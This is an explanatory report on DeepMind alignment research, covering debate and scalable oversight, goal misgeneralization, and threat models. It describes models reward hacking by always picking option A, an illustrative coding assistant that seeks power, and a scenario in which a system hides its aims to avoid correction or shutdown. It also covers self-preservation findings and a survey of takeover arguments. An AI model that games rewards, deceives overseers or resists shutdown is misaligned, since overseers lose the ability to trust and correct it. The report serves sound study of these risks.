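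However, Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving many of its claims slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice therefore has a guaranteed way to win only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small errors in the probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. By contrast, an argument that needs all of 100 claims to be true can fail even if each has only a 1% chance of being false. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including true ones, because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. It is therefore better suited to evidence from many studies than to a mathematical proof, for which the researchers suggested using proof-checking software.

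The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on his computation also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round, with one factor rising from about 33,000 for five claims to about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

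In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits, or single yes-or-no pieces of information, a judge must inspect. For a computation made up of 1,000 simple logical operations, 13 bits are enough: ten to read which operation the opponent disputes and three to check it. More generally, they proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly extended version of PSPACE. The judge therefore needs to read very little, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

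Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, objected that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The 2023 theorem doesn't assume equal ability, since it allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power, but it gives no guarantee if neither debater is honest. Chen and colleagues designed methods that use only one AI system. One group of these methods works when changing a small fraction of the human judgements would not alter the result, so the judge can rely on spot checks. Like prover-estimator debate, this group doesn't cover arguments in which everything depends on a single step.

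### Tests with weaker judges

Experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier tests by other groups. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about long texts. A year later Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when the language model GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues had more success with language models in 2024, mainly on the same set of reading questions. The judges in that test could not read the text, so the debaters' quotations gave them information they could not otherwise get.

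Kenton and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that included Shah, tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and every question had one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others tested knowledge, mathematics or logic without an article, and one used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides over three rounds, and four language models, most of them weaker, stood in for the human judge.

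Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer. Consultancy was easy to beat, because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge's own unaided answer was a more demanding test.

| Judge | With debate, where the article was hidden from the judge | With debate, on text tasks without an article |
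|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Even in the first group of tasks, judges did best when they could read the article themselves. In the second group, only GPT-3.5 benefited from debate. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if debate had no effect, was just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is weak evidence when there are several comparisons. On the image task, debate made no significant difference.

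Debate looked more useful when the AI system could choose which answer to defend. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard only its side tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers, though somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Training the model on verdicts reached after a debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce its mistakes.

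The researchers suspected that the judges partly caused the disappointing results. Developers usually tune language models to answer questions directly, so the models may have had little training in judging debates. In 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, 11 of the errors came from the judge's faulty logic, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. The judge's role was less clear in 12 failures on TruthfulQA, where half of the questions were ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues suggested training models specifically to judge debates, but did not test this.

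They also prompted the debaters without training them, whereas the theory's guarantees apply to trained debaters. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the team's scalable oversight work was now debate experiments, which it had not yet published. The team has therefore not shown publicly whether training improves on the 2024 results.

In another of its studies, people checked facts in AI-written answers. Evidence gathered by an AI system helped them a lot, but when they also saw the system's reasoning and confidence, they could trust the system too much and become less accurate.

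### Process-based feedback and the capabilities objection

A simpler way to supervise reasoning is to give feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with feedback on final answers alone, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. A model trained on people's worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained only for correct final answers got 23.5% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger, with a mistaken step in 11.4% of the first model's correct solutions and 19.8% of the second's, although disagreement between raters makes these figures uncertain. One solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Adding reward models reduced both kinds of error, to 12.7% and 3.4% in the best system. Even a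 reward model trained only on final answers was good at recognising sound steps. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result might not carry over to other subjects, because bad reasoning seldom produces a right answer in mathematics, whereas manipulating users can raise their satisfaction ratings.

The best previous system got 16.8% of final answers wrong, so this research on supervision also produced a more capable model. A method that gets strong performance from weak human feedback is useful to anyone who wants more powerful AI. Filan asked Irving in 2022 whether work on better explanations was close to ordinary capabilities research and might make the problem worse. Irving agreed that this was a relevant worry.

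Irving's defence was that people's understanding of AI systems has to keep pace with the systems' power. He thought researchers must get models to explain themselves honestly and make the process robust to human mistakes and limitations. He did not think honest explanations alone would be enough, so he felt forced into work with "capability gains attached to it". He accepted that this might bring AGI sooner and left the net effect as an open question. The same worry later contributed to his decision to leave DeepMind.

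## What did the Alignment team learn about how AI systems go wrong?

DeepMind's researchers hoped debate would help people give AI systems better feedback. The Alignment team's best-known research was on goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the feedback is correct.

### Goal misgeneralization

Di Langosco and colleagues had already demonstrated this problem in three simple games. In one of them, CoinRun, an agent dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It could still play well, but it had learned to run right rather than to collect the coin.

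*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) broadened the definition of goal misgeneralization, which had applied only to reinforcement learning, to cover any learning system. It occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal instead. A model is capable of a task if a small amount of tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well, though the researchers called this definition provisional. Behaviour fits a goal if it achieves the goal well without such tuning. The model need not want anything or represent its goal internally.

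Their main example was an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

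The same agent could also fail by losing competence. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. With the bad partner, it still navigated skilfully around obstacles, and this skill made the result worse, because an agent that did nothing would usually have scored about zero. This failure was also not specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong. The designers had rewarded the agent only for visiting the right spheres, although a separate part of its training taught it to predict where its partner was.

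A low score alone doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 study of game-playing agents, describes one way to check. In a game where a mouse uses keys to open chests, the test levels had at most three chests within reach. A mouse carrying more than three keys was therefore probably putting too much effort into collecting keys, rather than playing incompetently.

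Shah and colleagues designed their second example, a grid-based game, to produce the failure. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned nothing. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, then tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still pursued apples to some extent, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

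The third example involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher a prompt with ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The researchers had told it in the prompt to answer once it knew all the values, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

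A fourth case was less certain. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had mostly used innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same response. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was wrong and the case was specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, so Shah and colleagues called the case only a "possible example".

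### Why varied training helps, and where it stops

When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent earned almost as much reward even when the coin was invisible. It had apparently been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. The researchers then trained agents with the coin at random positions in the last fifth of the level, and these agents learned to find it anywhere. Even this small change meant that running to the end no longer guaranteed a reward, so training no longer rewarded that goal as much as getting the coin.

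It is hard to know which conditions to vary during training, because so many stay fixed. Shah and colleagues imagined an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever the user preferred, but it might have learned to book restaurants instead. Training would not have distinguished the two goals, because nobody would have thought to include a pandemic.

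Another possible remedy is to keep several models that all fit the training data and consult a person whenever their outputs differ, though this could make a system too cautious to be useful. Shah and colleagues also suggested interpretability and debate, which might reveal that a model has information indicating that its behaviour is unwanted. In the team's 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues still warned that even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, because a system could behave differently in new conditions. They planned further work on adversarial training, monitoring and ways for models to estimate their own uncertainty.

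The 2022 examples also give little evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers designed most of them to produce it and show that it could happen. They called for studies that would change many fixed features of training one at a time and count how often a model then pursued the wrong goal. They also wanted to know whether the problem grows or shrinks as models get larger.

### Evidence from language models in 2026

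In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models of several sizes on 1,266 school mathematics problems, which they had turned into multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A. Every reward went to a correct answer, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

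On 135 new questions with the answers in random positions, many models kept choosing A. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right. After training with shuffled answers, it got 82% right. Some models worked out the correct number but then chose A. The table gives the share of all test questions on which a model's reasoning supported the right answer but its final choice was wrong, as judged by another language model.

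| Model (parameters) | Shuffled answers | Answer always A | After retraining on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

These cases fit the 2022 definition well, since the correct reasoning shows that the models could still do the mathematics. It is less certain how often they occurred. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the 3-billion-parameter model's rate at 19% rather than 66%. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama's poor result shows that size alone doesn't prevent it.

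The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, the smallest Qwen model in the table chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Retraining on shuffled answers reduced the habit unevenly, and in two of that model's three runs it still chose A on about 84% of these questions. Developers who tested the model only on mathematics could therefore miss part of the problem.

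Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately created a more extreme failure. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, using questions that differed only in whether they were labelled A or B. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The training changed which existing behaviour the model used but did not remove its ability to answer. The researchers described such models as existence proofs and did not expect natural failures to look much like them.

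*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave much more widely. The two overlap only partly, because some emergent misalignment experiments use bad training data in the form of harmful advice. The 2026 evidence shows that language models can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often this happens in commercial training.

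### How a wrong goal could become a catastrophe

An agent that follows the wrong partner in a game does no lasting harm, but a much more capable system might. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (November 2022), Kenton, Shah and other members of the team considered how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it caused one at all. They did not estimate the chance of such a catastrophe.

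Their scenario begins with a large model tuned by RLHF. Some of the feedback is wrong, and the model also generalizes incorrectly from correct feedback. The group thought this second problem, goal misgeneralization, contributed slightly more to the risk. Training produces a system that compares plans by their consequences and chooses the one that best serves an unintended goal. Because power helps with almost any goal, the system seeks it. It also hides its aims so that people won't correct it or shut it down, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Interpretability tools fail to reveal the deception, and the people in charge do not respond adequately to earlier warnings.

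Correct feedback can't rule out this outcome, because a deceptive system may behave in training exactly as an honest one would. The group counted feedback as good if it rewarded what a competent, well-meaning AI would do, whatever the system's reasons for doing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues had illustrated the danger with a coding assistant that learns to make programmers click "merge", the button that accepts its work. Writing useful code is the best way to get clicks until the assistant can hack banks and bribe people. They thought this particular story quite implausible, but knew of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

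The group also acknowledged gaps in the case for the scenario. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), its members assessed a similar story by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. They noted that there was little evidence at the time of AI systems developing a tendency to seek power, and that it was unclear why training would be likely to produce a deceptive strategy. They also reviewed an account by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six claims to estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The group thought this method might give too low a figure because people hesitate to assign any single claim a probability close to 100%.

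One reader objected that the scenario needed too many steps, because RLHF already rewards answers that mislead people and widespread deception could arise without any system that plans to gain power. One author replied with his personal guess that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would be perhaps 20 times more likely to involve explicit deception than not. He also had a practical reason to concentrate on deception. A deceptive system must in some sense know that its designers would disapprove, and researchers might be able to extract that knowledge without first having to specify everything people value.

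A later review of *Clarifying AI X-risk* again endorsed the scenario but questioned whether deceptive alignment was likely in language models, because it was unclear whether they would pursue goals consistently enough to have a reason to deceive.

### The "AGI ruin" survey

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to end in disaster. That August, eight members of the Alignment team gave their opinions on these arguments, and Krakovna (2022) published their responses in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

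The respondents largely agreed with Yudkowsky about the technical dangers. They accepted that AI would not stop at human ability and that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They mostly agreed that training a system on the right objective does not ensure that it adopts that objective, and that there is no reliable test of whether an output is "aligned". They also agreed that planning towards a goal conflicts with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, but several hoped to avoid this by not building systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly.

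The team disagreed much more with Yudkowsky's view of what people could do. He had argued that someone would need to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The team agreed that the period of danger had to end, but thought this could happen through regulation, cooperation and gradual improvements in safety. Most respondents also rejected his claims that a world on course to survive would already have a plan and that researchers must be able to think of all the dangers for themselves.

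The team disagreed about other arguments. Some members thought the leading Western AI companies could agree to slow down, and others doubted it. They also differed on whether limited AI systems could help end the danger, whether capabilities would spread to new situations more readily than good goals, and whether advanced AI would think in concepts people couldn't understand. Much of this disagreement depended on whether AI would improve smoothly, and whether it would become useful for safety research before it became good at deception.

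The survey was a rough measure even of these eight people's opinions. Respondents often accepted a statement but not what Yudkowsky concluded from it, and a single rating could not record both views. Krakovna wrote that separate scores would have been better. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's original arguments, and others rated one- or two-sentence summaries. The published tables also sorted each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the same people were pessimistic throughout.

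Krakovna reviewed the survey around the end of 2023. She had not repeated it, but she expected the overall pattern still to hold, perhaps with slightly more disagreement with Yudkowsky. Progress on AI governance had made her more hopeful about international cooperation. She also thought language models were surprisingly weak at pursuing goals, given how capable they were. She thought their usefulness for alignment research was somewhat ahead of their ability to deceive, but warned that this could change.

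### Shah's view in 2025

Shah has consistently been unconvinced by confident predictions about whether AI will be dangerous. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that nobody had a very compelling argument that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe. But he thought sceptical machine learning researchers should be persuaded by the conceptual argument that a network trained with a correct reward will not necessarily pursue that reward.

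In the December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah again called catastrophic misalignment plausible and said this justified a lot of work to prevent it, but he did not expect it by default. Some researchers argue that flawed feedback will teach AI systems to deceive people. Shah agreed that this could easily happen, but pointed out that companies train systems on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, not years. He would therefore expect a system to learn to cheat for a high score within that period, while taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal.

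This is a reason to doubt the catastrophic scenario, but it depends on how systems generalise. Shah accepted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. The 2022 research on goal misgeneralization can't settle whether it would, because it shows that training can produce different goals but not which one it will produce.

Shah was also unpersuaded by existing examples of AI systems scheming. Some looked to him like a model playing an incompetent villain from science fiction. In others, a model had misled its trainers to avoid helping with something harmful, which he thought an aligned system might also do. In his team's own research, Shah and Farquhar reported that apparent attempts at self-preservation resulted from ambiguous instructions.

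He also took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models. His original worry was about systems whose work people could no longer follow, and he said in 2025 that these did not yet exist. He expected many problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. But safety methods would still have to work once AI became powerful enough to take over, and a misaligned system might wait until then to misbehave.

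Shah thought Yudkowsky's arguments showed that misaligned goals were plausible, but did not see how they showed that such goals were extremely likely. He declined to argue the case in detail, calling Yudkowsky's position "a very deep worldview" in which an answer to one part tends to lead to another.

### What became of the team's other research

Much of the team's other work tried to find out what was happening inside a model. One project traced how Chinchilla, after determining the answer to a multiple-choice question, selected the matching letter. In 2024 Shah and colleagues considered this a success because it showed that methods developed on small models could work on a much larger one. The team then concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features that people may be able to interpret. By July 2026 sparse autoencoders had produced mostly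 negative results on practical tasks, and the team had moved most of its interpretability effort elsewhere.

Another project, Tracr, turned programs that people already understood into neural network weights, so that researchers could check whether their interpretability tools recovered the right explanation. Other groups used Tracr less than the team had hoped because its networks were too different from ones trained in the ordinary way.

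The team also tested methods for finding what a language model "believes" without learning from correct answers. The researchers wanted to show that a model contains many features that resemble truth, such as the beliefs of other people. They did not quite succeed, probably because their model was too weak, but they found enough misleading features to make several methods fail.

The team explained grokking, a network's delayed improvement, by comparing the efficiency of the network's internal circuits, and correctly predicted several new effects. The team hoped that understanding training this way would make AI safer, but by 2024 this had mostly not happened. It decided not to invest further in the area, though it still thought others should.

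The team continued its research on causal models, first developing algorithms for identifying which parts of a system behave like an agent, then showing that an agent needs a causal model of the world to cope well with changing conditions. By 2026 it had also proved that generally competent agents must learn world models, and that observers can identify these models from the agents' behaviour. Its researchers were trying to turn the theory into practical tests of whether language models pursue goals.

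Dangerous capability evaluations grew the most. Shah and colleagues described the team's 2024 evaluations as the broadest set published by then, and Google ran them on its Gemini and Gemma models. This work became part of Frontier Safety, whose framework now also covers misalignment and harmful manipulation.

Shah nevertheless told Wiblin that safety researchers put too much emphasis on testing models before release. He thought abilities usually improved smoothly enough to predict, so a sudden dangerous jump from one model to the next was unlikely. But he thought small changes in training could considerably alter a model's tendency to misbehave, so developers needed to test for that before each release.
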